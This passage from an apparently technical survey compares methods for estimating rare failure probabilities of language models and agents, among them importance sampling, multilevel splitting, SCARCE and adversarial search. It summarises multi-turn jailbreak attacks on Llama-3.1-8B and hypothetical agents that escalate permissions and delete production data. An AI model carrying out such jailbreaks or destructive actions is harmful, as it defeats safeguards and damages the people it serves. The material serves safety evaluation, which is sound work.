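P(y) cancels out, so the weights depend only on the score and the K constants, not on the long product of token ratios that makes other proposals unstable. The constants are not known in advance, but each is an average, so the method can estimate them from the same samples by solving for all of them together.

Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The events they studied were stories that are unusually hard to read, according to a standard readability formula, and stories to which the model gives an unusually high or low probability. They chose these scores because both are easy to compute and require no expertise in AI safety. They considered only ordinary sampling directly comparable to their method, and it can confirm estimates for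 moderately rare stories but not for the rarest ones. They hope that accurate probabilities for a few prompts can be used in the forecasts described in the previous section.

### Training a proposal

The method of Yang and colleagues, Iterative Unalignment, also fixes the prompt. Its proposal is a copy of the original model with retrained parameters, which can change the model's behaviour in more varied ways than a steering vector can. At first the copy never fails, so there are no failures to learn from. Training therefore maximises

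S − λR,

where S is a surrogate, a score that rises as the copy gets closer to the event, and R is a penalty for departing from the original model. If the event is that a certain word appears, S is the average log-probability of that word across all positions. It provides guidance long before the word first appears.

R adds up, over every step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the copy to the original, computed from the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. This divergence is easier to measure than D, the spread of the weights, because it depends mainly on replies that the copy writes often. Penalising D directly would be the more obvious choice, since D determines the error, but D depends mostly on failures that the copy seldom produces. A batch of the copy's samples therefore tends to underestimate D most when coverage is worst.

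If the strength of the penalty, λ, is too low, the copy settles on a few easy ways of producing the event and the estimate comes out far too small, but if λ is too high, the copy rarely produces the event. Training raises λ whenever the effective sample size of the latest batch falls below a target. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee coverage, because the effective sample size can stay high even when the samples miss whole groups of failures. For events defined by a single word, training uses 38,400 replies, after which the copy is frozen and the estimate is computed from new samples.

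### Checking estimates down to 10^-9

The main advance over earlier experiments is in the reference probabilities. Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In 246 of these events, a given token appears anywhere in a reply of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. To estimate the probability of such an event, the tester generates ordinary replies and, for each one, adds up the probabilities that the model gives the token at every position until it first appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that the token appears, so the tester averages it over many replies. If the model gives a token a probability of 10^-10 at each of ten positions, every reply contributes 10^-9, although the token would appear only about once in a billion replies. About a million replies per setting were enough to estimate a probability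 of 4 × 10^-9 to within about 1%.

The methods under test could not use the shortcut and had to base their estimates on whether the token appeared. Real failures have no such shortcut, so the experiment shows that importance sampling can be accurate for probabilities of 10^-9, but not that it will be accurate for failures that matter.

The usual measure of accuracy, the average squared relative error, favors estimates that are far too low. For p = 10^-9 and 128 samples, naive Monte Carlo has an average squared relative error of nearly 8 million, because on the rare occasions when the event appears in the sample, the estimated probability is almost 1%. A method that always gives an estimate of zero has an error of 1, so it scores far better. Yang and colleagues therefore measured error in orders of magnitude, treated an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong, and compared methods by the number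 of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The table shows results by that standard for ten-token replies from GPT-2 Small. The last column divides the computing time of naive Monte Carlo by that of Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Event | Probability | Samples, naive Monte Carlo | Samples, after training | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
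| One rare token (average of ten events) | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "a", "the", "king" in that order | 3.0 × 10^-5 | 99,000 | 256 | 1.4 |
| "the", "was", "village" in any order | 8.1 × 10^-5 | 37,000 | 640 | 0.56 |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order | 6.6 × 10^-3 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |

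For the single tokens in the first row, the method took about four minutes, while naive Monte Carlo would have taken nearly five days. The paper's headline average gain of more than 800-fold comes from tokens in this probability range. The gain held for all three reply lengths and at every level of accuracy plotted. Even with only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for tokens between 10^-9 and 10^-7 were within a factor of about 15. An operator could use an estimate that rough to tell whether to expect one failure a year or one a day.

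For the more common events, training uses more computing than it saves. The estimate in the bottom row took about 150 times as much computing as simply running the model. The break-even point for these three-word events lies between 10^-5 and 10^-4, which is about the lowest rate at which Angell and colleagues could check their estimates. Their proposal takes less computing to reuse because the same one serves every request, whereas Iterative Unalignment trains a new one for each event.

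Importance sampling saved fewer samples when an event could happen in more ways. When three words may appear in any order, the proposal has to cover all six orders, and the saving was at most 196-fold, compared with 2,090-fold for a fixed order. Results were also weaker on Gemma-2, the larger model. Estimating single tokens in the first row's range took 1,445 samples on Gemma-2, about four times as many as on GPT-2 Small, and errors at a fixed 128 samples were larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens may be partly responsible. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but current deployed models are far larger than either.

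In the remaining 63 events, a simple word-counting classifier rates a reply as profane with more than a given confidence. These events come closest to an ordinary safety test, but none is very rare. The rarest has a probability of about 6 × 10^-5, and the reference value for it, estimated by direct counting, has a relative error of 18%. At the strictest cutoff on GPT-2 Small, 64 importance samples were as accurate as about 35,000 naive samples. By the paper's timings, generating those 35,000 replies takes less time than training the proposal.

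### A comparison by a competing team

Yang and colleagues also ran the tilted Markov chains of Dorman and colleagues on five tokens, using ten-token replies from GPT-2 Small. The chains used the surrogate that guides Iterative Unalignment as their score and had 1.38 times that method's computing budget.

| Token | Reference | Tilted Markov chains | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 6.2 × 10^-4 |
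| "atten" | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 7.5 × 10^-6 |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^-6 |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | 9.4 × 10^-8 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^-8 |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the chains move, because rewriting the end of one reply at a time may never lead to an isolated group of replies that contains the token. They also point out that chains can pass the standard convergence test without having found the event, much as the effective sample size can look perfect when half the failures are missing.

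The result deserves caution because it comes from the developers of a competing method, who used one fixed set of tilts for all five tokens without tuning them for each. The tilts also look weak, because even at the strongest, a reply was only 2.7 times more likely to be chosen if the target token was 2.7 times more probable at every position. Across all samples, "mere" appeared just 1.7 times as often as in the unmodified model. Naive Monte Carlo would most likely also have found no "iminary" in the same number of replies. The chains therefore did little better than ordinary sampling, but the experiment doesn't show whether stronger tilts would have reached the rarer tokens.

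### The need for a good surrogate

Iterative Unalignment had an advantage in all these tests because the surrogate described the event almost exactly. To test a less exact match, Yang and colleagues trained one proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of other events. The error grew when the event also required other words, and when other words could replace "connect".

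If the surrogate covers more than the event, the proposal wastes samples on replies that don't count. If it covers less, some failures get too little probability under the proposal, and the estimate is precise but too low. So a surrogate that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow. For example, to estimate how often an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. Every such failure includes that command, so the surrogate covers them all, although in many sampled runs the agent will lack permission and delete nothing.

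They have not tried this on an agent, and it depends on knowing a step that every version of the failure must include. If the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting the file, a surrogate built around the delete command would miss that route, and the omission would not be visible in the weights.

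## Multilevel splitting experiments on language models

In multilevel splitting, the tester pauses the runs at intervals, copies the ones that have come closest to the failure and drops the rest. This leaves the model unaltered, so the method needs no importance weights, which become unmanageable for long runs. All the experiments in this section measured failures of a single model or agent, not of interacting agents.

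### The algorithm

The tester needs a progress score, which says how close an unfinished run is to the failure, and thresholds L₁ to L_K in ascending order. Passing L_K means that the run has failed. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start N runs and continue each one until its score passes L₁ or the run ends.
2. Record the share of runs that passed.
3. Drop the runs that didn't pass, and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N runs again.
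4. Continue every copy from the point where its parent passed the threshold, until it passes the next one or ends. Copies of the same run soon diverge, because the model samples each token at random.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to L_K and multiply the recorded shares.

A run can't fail without passing every threshold, so

p = P(pass L₁) × P(pass L₂ | passed L₁) × … × P(pass L_K | passed L_K₋₁),

and each recorded share estimates one of these factors.

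Suppose p = 10^-9 and nine thresholds divide the way to the failure so evenly that a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next. With 10,000 runs per level, about 1,000 pass each threshold. The relative variance of one recorded share (its variance divided by the square of its mean) is

(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009.

If the errors at different levels are small and independent, their relative variances add. The total over nine levels is 0.0081, a relative error of 9%, and the whole test takes 90,000 partial runs. For the same relative error, naive Monte Carlo needs 1/(0.0081 × 10^-9), or about 1.2 × 10^11, complete runs. Estimating a failure a thousand times rarer would take only three more levels, or 30,000 more partial runs, and would raise the relative error to about 10%.

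The exact number of levels matters little in this ideal case. For a given total number of runs, the error is smallest when about a fifth of the runs pass each threshold, but letting a tenth pass takes only about 10% more runs for the same error.

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951 for simulations of particles passing through a shield, where the depth a particle has reached is a natural progress score. A threshold fixed in advance may be too high for any run to pass. Adaptive splitting avoids this by choosing each threshold from the scores of the current runs, for example so that the top tenth pass.

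Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 for structural engineering, uses adaptive thresholds. It also handles events that don't unfold over time, such as a random combination of loads that makes a building collapse. Copies of a combination would otherwise stay identical, so the method sends each copy on a random walk through nearby combinations and rejects any step that falls below the current threshold.

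### What a poor progress score does

The 9% figure assumes that all runs at a threshold have the same chance of going on to fail. The only score that guarantees this is the chance of failure itself, which the tester doesn't know. Suppose that, on average, only one in 1,000 runs that pass some threshold can still fail. If 1,000 runs pass, there is a 37% chance that none of them can, and the final estimate will then be zero.

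The copies also share ancestors. In the ideal case, with exactly ten copies of each survivor, the 1,000 failures at the last level descend from about 200 of the 10,000 runs the tester started. If something early in the run decides the outcome, such as how an agent reads its instructions, the 1,000 failures contain only about 200 separate examples of it.

A score can also miss a whole route to the failure. Suppose the failure is an agent destroying a production database, and the score gives points for finding the password, connecting and preparing a delete command. An agent that restores an old backup over the database earns no points until the damage is done. If 90% of a failure probability of 10^-9 comes from this route, nearly every test will give an estimate of about 10^-10, which is ten times too low. Roughly one test in 110,000 will include such a run at the first level and give an estimate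 near 10^-4. These rare high estimates bring the average up to the true probability, so the method is unbiased, as importance sampling is.

### Copying promising unfinished answers

Weighted Ensemble, which Huber and Kim developed in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind, keeps some runs from every part of the score range instead of dropping those with low scores. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. The method starts N answers, each with a weight of 1/N, and pauses them at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it groups the unfinished answers by score and draws an equal number from each group, N in total, with each answer's chance of being drawn proportional to its weight. The answers drawn from a group split that group's total weight equally. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the final answers that the judge counts as failures.

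For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look likely to end in the failure. Those 10 have a total weight of 0.01. After the draw, 500 copies of them share that weight, at 0.00002 each, while the 500 answers drawn from the other 990 have a weight of 0.00198 each. A copy that ends in the failure therefore adds only 0.00002 to the estimate.

All the text comes from the original model, and every group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. Bad groups make the estimate noisier instead. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis, each checkpoint adds about

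(1/N) × Σ π²(U + V)/α

to the variance when N is large. The sum runs over the groups. π is the share of the model's answers that belong in a group and α is the share of the N places that the group receives. V measures how much the members differ in their chance of failing, and U how much that chance will typically change before the next checkpoint. Good groups put answers with similar prospects together, which makes V small. The formula also implies that the best α for a group is proportional to π√(U + V), so the equal shares in the experiments were probably not the most efficient choice.

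In the main test, a model with 33 million parameters continued the opening of a children's story, and a continuation counted as a failure if a classifier scored it as toxic. For one opening, about a million ordinary samples gave a reference failure probability of 1.24 × 10^-5. Each method then had 14,336 samples per estimate. Liu and colleagues formed the groups at random, by the classifier's score for the unfinished text, or by a hybrid rule. The hybrid rule first clustered the unfinished texts by the model's internal activations and later switched to the classifier's score, because the first few words seldom show whether a story will turn toxic.

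They also ran Angell and colleagues' importance sampling and Twisted SMC, both of which alter the model's sampling. Twisted SMC learns to predict whether an unfinished answer will end in the event. The last column of the table divides the number of samples that naive Monte Carlo would need by the number that each method needs, so a value below 1 means that the method is worse than naive Monte Carlo.

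| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Estimates of zero | Gain over naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.1 × 10^-5 | 7.0 × 10^-5 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, classifier's score | 1.9 × 10^-5 | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best hybrid | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 4.3 × 10^-5 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
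| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 10.9% | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues give the gain only for Weighted Ensemble. The gains for the other two methods are calculated from their standard deviations using the same formula.

Individual estimates can be unreliable even when the estimator is unbiased, as the results for random groups show. More than 90% of those estimates were zero, compared with an expected 84% for naive Monte Carlo with the same number of samples. The few nonzero estimates averaged about 20 times the reference, so the overall average could still be near the right value.

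The best hybrid is only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, compared with a factor of a million in the ideal case. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 1.6 times the reference probability, so one run gives little more than the probability's order of magnitude. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the hybrid's average was within about 4% of the reference, but the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories, which makes it uncertain by 28%. The small differences between the methods' averages are therefore weak evidence of which method is more accurate.

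Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests from StrongREJECT. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report three requests with failure probabilities of 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%. These failures are too common to need a rare-event method. With 1,024 samples per estimate, the hybrid's estimates for the two more common failures had a standard deviation of about 20% of the reference value, while naive Monte Carlo would have had 16% and 19%. The hybrid varied clearly less only for the rarest failure, with a standard deviation of 27% instead of 62%. These figures come from five repetitions.

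Weighted Ensemble has a more convincing advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as failures, which raised the reference from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. They recalculated every estimate from the existing samples. The hybrids' estimates stayed within about 2% of the new reference on average, while those from Twisted SMC and Angell and colleagues' method were about 60% too low. A proposal model that favours one kind of failure rarely produces the kinds that a later definition adds. Weighted Ensemble's samples all come from the original model, so a developer can reuse them if the new failures are common enough to appear.

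### Splitting among a model's activations

Webb and colleagues brought adaptive splitting to neural networks in 2019 to assess how robust image classifiers are. A random walk can move through images by changing pixels slightly, but text can't be changed in such small steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to a language model's activations, which can be changed by any amount.

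Their method, GA-AMLS, addresses the problem that Wu and Hilton posed: the probability that a random input makes a small transformer choose one particular next token. It has four steps:

1. Record the final activations for 65,536 random inputs and rescale them so that all 512 dimensions have equal variance and no correlation.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the rescaled activations. The default is a Student-t distribution in each dimension, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does.
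3. Score each activation by the target token's output score minus the highest score of any other token. The model chooses the target once this difference is above zero.
4. Keep the best 40% of 2,000 activations, copy them up to 2,000 again, move each copy 900 random steps without letting it fall below the threshold, and repeat until the score reaches zero.

Each step moves an activation u to u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h)ξ, where π is the fitted distribution, ξ is random noise and h sets the step size. The middle term pulls the activation towards values that are more likely under the fitted distribution. A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects the move, so that in the long run the copies follow the fitted distribution above the threshold.

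Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with Wu and Hilton's importance samplers and their method of recombining activations, on the same models and target tokens. To do so they needed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. If the true probability is p and the estimate is x, the loss is proportional to

∫ from p to x of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt,

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite at x = 0. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2 it costs about five times as much, and an estimate 100 times too low costs 26 times as much as one 100 times too high. The loss only scores the methods and plays no part in the estimates. The table gives average losses, so lower is better.

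| Layers in the model | Equal penalties: recombining | Equal penalties: GA-AMLS | Underestimates cost more: recombining | Underestimates cost more: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS does better if overestimates and underestimates matter equally, though much of its advantage comes from the rarest tokens, whose reference probabilities are the least certain. Recombining, the cruder method, tends to overestimate, so it does better by a factor of 5 to 85 if underestimates matter more. A developer who wants to avoid underestimating a risk would therefore prefer recombining, which is also 300 to 400 times faster.

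The importance samplers did worst under both penalties because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had found the opposite ranking, but they had used a fitted curve that turned the zeros into usable numbers. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. They also corrected an error in the published code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results.

Sampling noise accounts for little of the error in GA-AMLS estimates. At p = 10^-9, the method's settings would give a relative error of about 13% in the ideal case, and repeated runs for the same token agreed closely. But the errors varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5 to more than 1,000), depending on the model and the kind of input. Repeating a run to check an estimate would therefore not reveal most of its error.

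Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution. They tested 12 tokens with random strings of hexadecimal digits as input and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. These made up 92% of estimates with a normal distribution, 8% with the default Student-t distribution, and none with a still heavier tail. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how often extreme activations occur, and 65,536 ordinary inputs provide very little evidence about that.

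GA-AMLS can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton considered this the main attraction of working with activations. But some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text, and the tester has no failing input to check. The tests covered only a single output token from models with at most four layers, so they don't show whether the fitted distribution would work for a large model or a long answer.

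### Learning the score from examples

A progress score for a jailbreak is hard to write by hand, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds one from labelled examples. It represents failures and normal cases as vectors of activations, looks for a direction or region in which the two differ, and scores new cases by how close they are to the failures. It then runs subset simulation on this score.

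The first test of SCARCE used a classifier of handwritten digits and estimated how often random changes to an image changed the classifier's answer. The average probability was about 0.4%. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an existing form of subset simulation, but the existing form was badly calibrated. It estimated 0.96% and reported failures for 70 of 100 images where the reference, a direct count, had none. SCARCE needed about 670,000 runs of the classifier per image, only a third fewer than the million used for the direct count.

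Wang and colleagues estimated the chance of a jailbreak across a population of users in which a share η are attackers. One model rewrote harmful requests over 20 turns to get past Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the replies. Depending on the turn, 5% to 25% of attacks succeeded. They multiplied this rate by η, which they varied between 10^-4 and 10^-1, and assumed that ordinary users never cause a jailbreak.

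The failures are therefore rare only because of the assumed η. A developer who knows η can estimate the failure rate from the success rate of attacks, which a few hundred ordinary runs would measure well enough. Wang and colleagues describe their population as a rescaling and leave realistic user behaviour to future work.

The learned score doesn't separate jailbreaks perfectly from other replies, so a correction follows the splitting. If A is the event that a reply scores above a chosen threshold, then

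P(jailbreak) = P(A) × precision/recall,

where precision is the share of replies in A that are jailbreaks and recall is the share of jailbreaks that are in A. Both come from labelled examples, so the method requires a collection of the failures that it is supposed to measure.

With the best score, the estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average for η of at least 10^-3. The 95% intervals around the reference probabilities extended about 28% either way. An independent estimate would normally differ from such an uncertain reference by more than 2.6%, so the close agreement suggests that the correction and the reference use largely the same data. The agreement confirms that the calculation is consistent, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks.

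Wang and colleagues also tested a second style of attack. When they reused the correction from the first style, the estimates were about 40% too low. The error fell to about 3% after they remeasured precision and recall on the new attacks, which a developer cannot do for an attack it has never seen.

The choice of score mattered most. Six kinds of score had average errors of 2.6%, 2.8%, 17%, 57%, 115% and about 4,000%. The score with the 57% error had been among the best for handwritten digits, and larger samples didn't correct the error. Wang and colleagues propose a statistic for choosing between scores without a reference. It ranked the best of the six first but put some of the others in the wrong order, and six scores are too few to show that it is reliable.

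Errors become harder to avoid as attackers become rarer. If ordinary replies are b times as likely as attack replies to fall in A, the estimate is too high by a fraction of about b(1 − η)/η. At η = 10^-3, b = 10^-3 roughly doubles the estimate, and at η = 10^-6, b = 10^-6 has the same effect. The progress score therefore has the same false-positive problem as judges of rare failures.

### Which error the SCARCE guarantee limits

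Wang and colleagues also prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that the estimate reaches 1/δ times the true probability, at any level of the algorithm, is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, an estimate has at most a 5% chance of being at least 20 times the true probability.

This guarantee limits only overestimates. It implies with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. If the estimate is 10^-9, the true probability is probably above 5 × 10^-11, but it could be 10^-6. A method that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee. The summary in the paper's appendix nevertheless calls the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound", which a reader could easily take to mean that the failure is no more likely than reported. A safety argument needs an upper limit on the true probability, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

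Any unbiased method has a similar guarantee. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its average. The same limit therefore applies to importance sampling and Weighted Ensemble if their estimates average to the true probability. SCARCE's theorem also shows that the limit holds at all levels at once, so a tester can stop early without invalidating it.

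The theorem also assumes that the estimate of each level's share is not too high on average. Adaptive thresholds cause a bias proportional to 1/N, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can go in either direction. Based on their results, they judge that the assumption held in their experiments.

A lower limit on the failure probability can help show that a system is unsafe. If the assumption holds and the estimate is 10^-6 per interaction, the true probability is at least 5 × 10^-8 with 95% confidence, which means at least 125 expected failures a day at 2.5 billion daily interactions. To show that a system is safe, the tester has to put an upper limit on the probability of failure through routes that the algorithm never visited. The rule of three does this for naive Monte Carlo, but it takes about 3/p runs without a failure to show that the probability is below p, and splitting was meant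 to avoid the need for that many runs.

### Multiplying the stages of an agent's task

Agents often work towards a goal in recognisable stages, which allows a simpler version of splitting. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* to estimate how likely an agent was to complete a dangerous task that it never completed in testing. They divided each task into milestones, measured how often the agent reached each milestone from the previous one, and multiplied the rates. The same arithmetic applies when the rare event is a failure rather than a success.

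Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of reaches each, so that it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 complete runs, about 95 stop before the first milestone and provide no data on the second. If the tester instead makes 100 attempts at each stage, the estimate has roughly a tenth of the variance for about the same amount of computation.

Other researchers checked such estimates on ten small tasks that involved running code and solving puzzles. Single agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo attempted each task, and each stage, 100 times. When only runs that passed all the milestones in order counted as successes, the estimates agreed with the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks. When any correct final answer counted, the estimates were usually too low, and on seven tasks the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence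 interval.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Measured, all milestones in order | Measured, any correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |

The agents had found routes that the milestones didn't cover. In one task, the designers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour. Agents also did steps in a different order, guessed an intermediate result or failed to submit one.

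This bias is worse than the noise that a poor progress score causes in proper splitting. The product of conditional probabilities equals p only if every failing run passes every threshold. Splitting ensures this by giving failure itself the highest score, so a run that fails by an unexpected route still counts on the rare occasions when it appears. A milestone estimate excludes such runs, however many attempts are made. The estimate is then too low, which is the most harmful kind of error for a developer assessing a dangerous capability or a rare failure.

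The starting point for a later stage can also cause errors in the estimate. On the program task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Agents that continued from these solutions rarely finished, which gave the estimate of 0.1%. When agents continued from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%, above their measured rate of 1%. Tests of rare failures would often have this problem, because the few runs that reach the later stages may be unrepresentative.

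When an agent never reached a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert look through several proposed actions and choose the most probable one that would make progress. If that action was number i on the list, they estimated the probability of the step as 1/(i(i + 1)). Even a step where the agent's first choice is right halves the overall estimate. In one of the ten tasks, the agent only had to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%.

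The researchers who ran the ten tasks suggested that the expert instead record the share of proposed actions that make progress, and multiply these shares. This method estimated a success rate of 98% for the doubling task but 24% for the freon task. In the freon task, the agent actually reached all the milestones in 58% of runs and a correct answer in 91%. The researchers concluded that only complete runs could reliably estimate or bound an agent's chance of success on realistic tasks.

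## Adversarial search for the configurations that fail

An agent may fail almost every time in one unusual configuration and hardly ever in any other. Ordinary runs will seldom include that configuration, and copying or reweighting them doesn't help if none comes near it. In adversarial search, the tester looks for it directly. The tester runs the system in one configuration, scores how close the run came to failure, and uses the score to choose the next configuration. The tester can vary the input, an opponent's behaviour, or settings such as which tools an agent has.

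### What a found failure proves

A found failure proves that the system can fail, but it doesn't show how often that will happen in use. The overall failure probability is a sum over all configurations c:

p = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c).

P(c) is the share of deployed runs that have configuration c, and P(failure | c) is the share of those runs that fail. A configuration that fails 90% of the time but occurs once in ten million runs contributes 9 × 10^-8 to the overall failure rate. At 100 million runs a week, that is nine failures a week.

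A search usually maximises P(failure | c) without accounting for P(c), so the configuration it finds with the highest failure rate may not be the one that adds most to the overall failure rate. If half of all runs share a common configuration that fails once in a million runs, that configuration adds 5 × 10^-7 to the overall rate, more than five times as much as the configuration that fails 90% of the time, yet the search would probably miss it.

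Once a search has found a configuration, the tester can measure its failure rate with few runs, since 100 are enough to tell 90% from 50%. Estimating P(c) requires data about real use, such as logs. If the tester knows both numbers for several separate configurations, multiplying the two for each configuration and adding the results gives a lower limit on p. An upper limit also has to account for every configuration the search never tried.

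### Likely collisions between aircraft

A search can find more relevant failures if it takes their probability into account. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing* for simulated aircraft carrying prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The systems on different aircraft exchange messages to avoid sending two aircraft the same way. The experiment therefore tested interacting agents, though not language models.

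The random events in the simulation were the pilots' manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction. The search chose these events instead of leaving them to chance. If x_t is the event at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation, the search maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

over all sequences that end in a near-collision. Each step earns the logarithm of its event's probability. A run that ends in a near-collision earns a bonus, and any other run loses points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft. The penalty guides the search before it has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing sequence with the highest score is also the most likely one.

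Lee and colleagues searched for near-collisions from 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 100 with three, counting any case in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found near-collisions in 18 of the two-aircraft searches and 25 of the three-aircraft searches. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

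The 18% is the success rate of the search, not the failure rate of the system. In about 6 million random encounters drawn from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7 × 10^-4, roughly a thousand times lower. The probability of the most likely failing sequence is not the failure rate either, because the failure rate includes all failing sequences. A million others, each a thousandth as likely, would together contribute a thousand times as much.

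One of the failures could occur only with three aircraft, so no test with two could have revealed it. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, which means one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from two others. Normally that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In the failures the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, got the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

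The same method can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and found them in ten. In 22 situations, the reverse search found near-collisions that occurred only with TCAS. The difference between ten and 22 is only borderline evidence by itself, but random simulations also favour ACAS X.

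### Learning from weaker agents

The penalty for distance helped the aircraft search because it showed which runs had nearly failed. For many failures, a run either fails or doesn't, and nothing shows how close it came. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem for two agents that each acted alone in simulation, one driving a car and the other keeping a humanoid body upright. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need millions of episodes to learn from its falls. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often during training.

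The researchers used those earlier failures to train a network that predicts f(x), the chance of failure from starting condition x. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the same network to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The table gives the number of episodes each task required.

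| Task | Agent | Random testing | With the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median agent) | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Find one failure (median agent) | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95% probability | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95% probability | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

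For the humanoid, the gain was about 90 times smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure. A search can keep returning to the worst kind of start, but an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. The proposal distribution was therefore less extreme than the search. It drew starting conditions in proportion to P(x)√f(x), which minimises the estimate's variance when chance still affects the outcome after the start.

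Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. This check is stronger evidence than a count of the failures found, but it covers failure rates only down to about one in 100,000.

They also tried simply rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid agent, none of those starts still caused a failure, though the agent could fail from others. A developer who tests a new language model only on its predecessor's known failures could be misled in the same way.

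The predictor relies on the final agent failing in ways related to its weaker versions' failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the two sets of failures look nothing alike. That could happen when a failure requires a new ability. For example, weaker models can't show how an agent will misuse a tool that only the final model can operate.

### Superhuman Go programs

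Go programs show that a system can fail very often in one configuration and still do well for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent could query KataGo's neural network but had no access to its parameters. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

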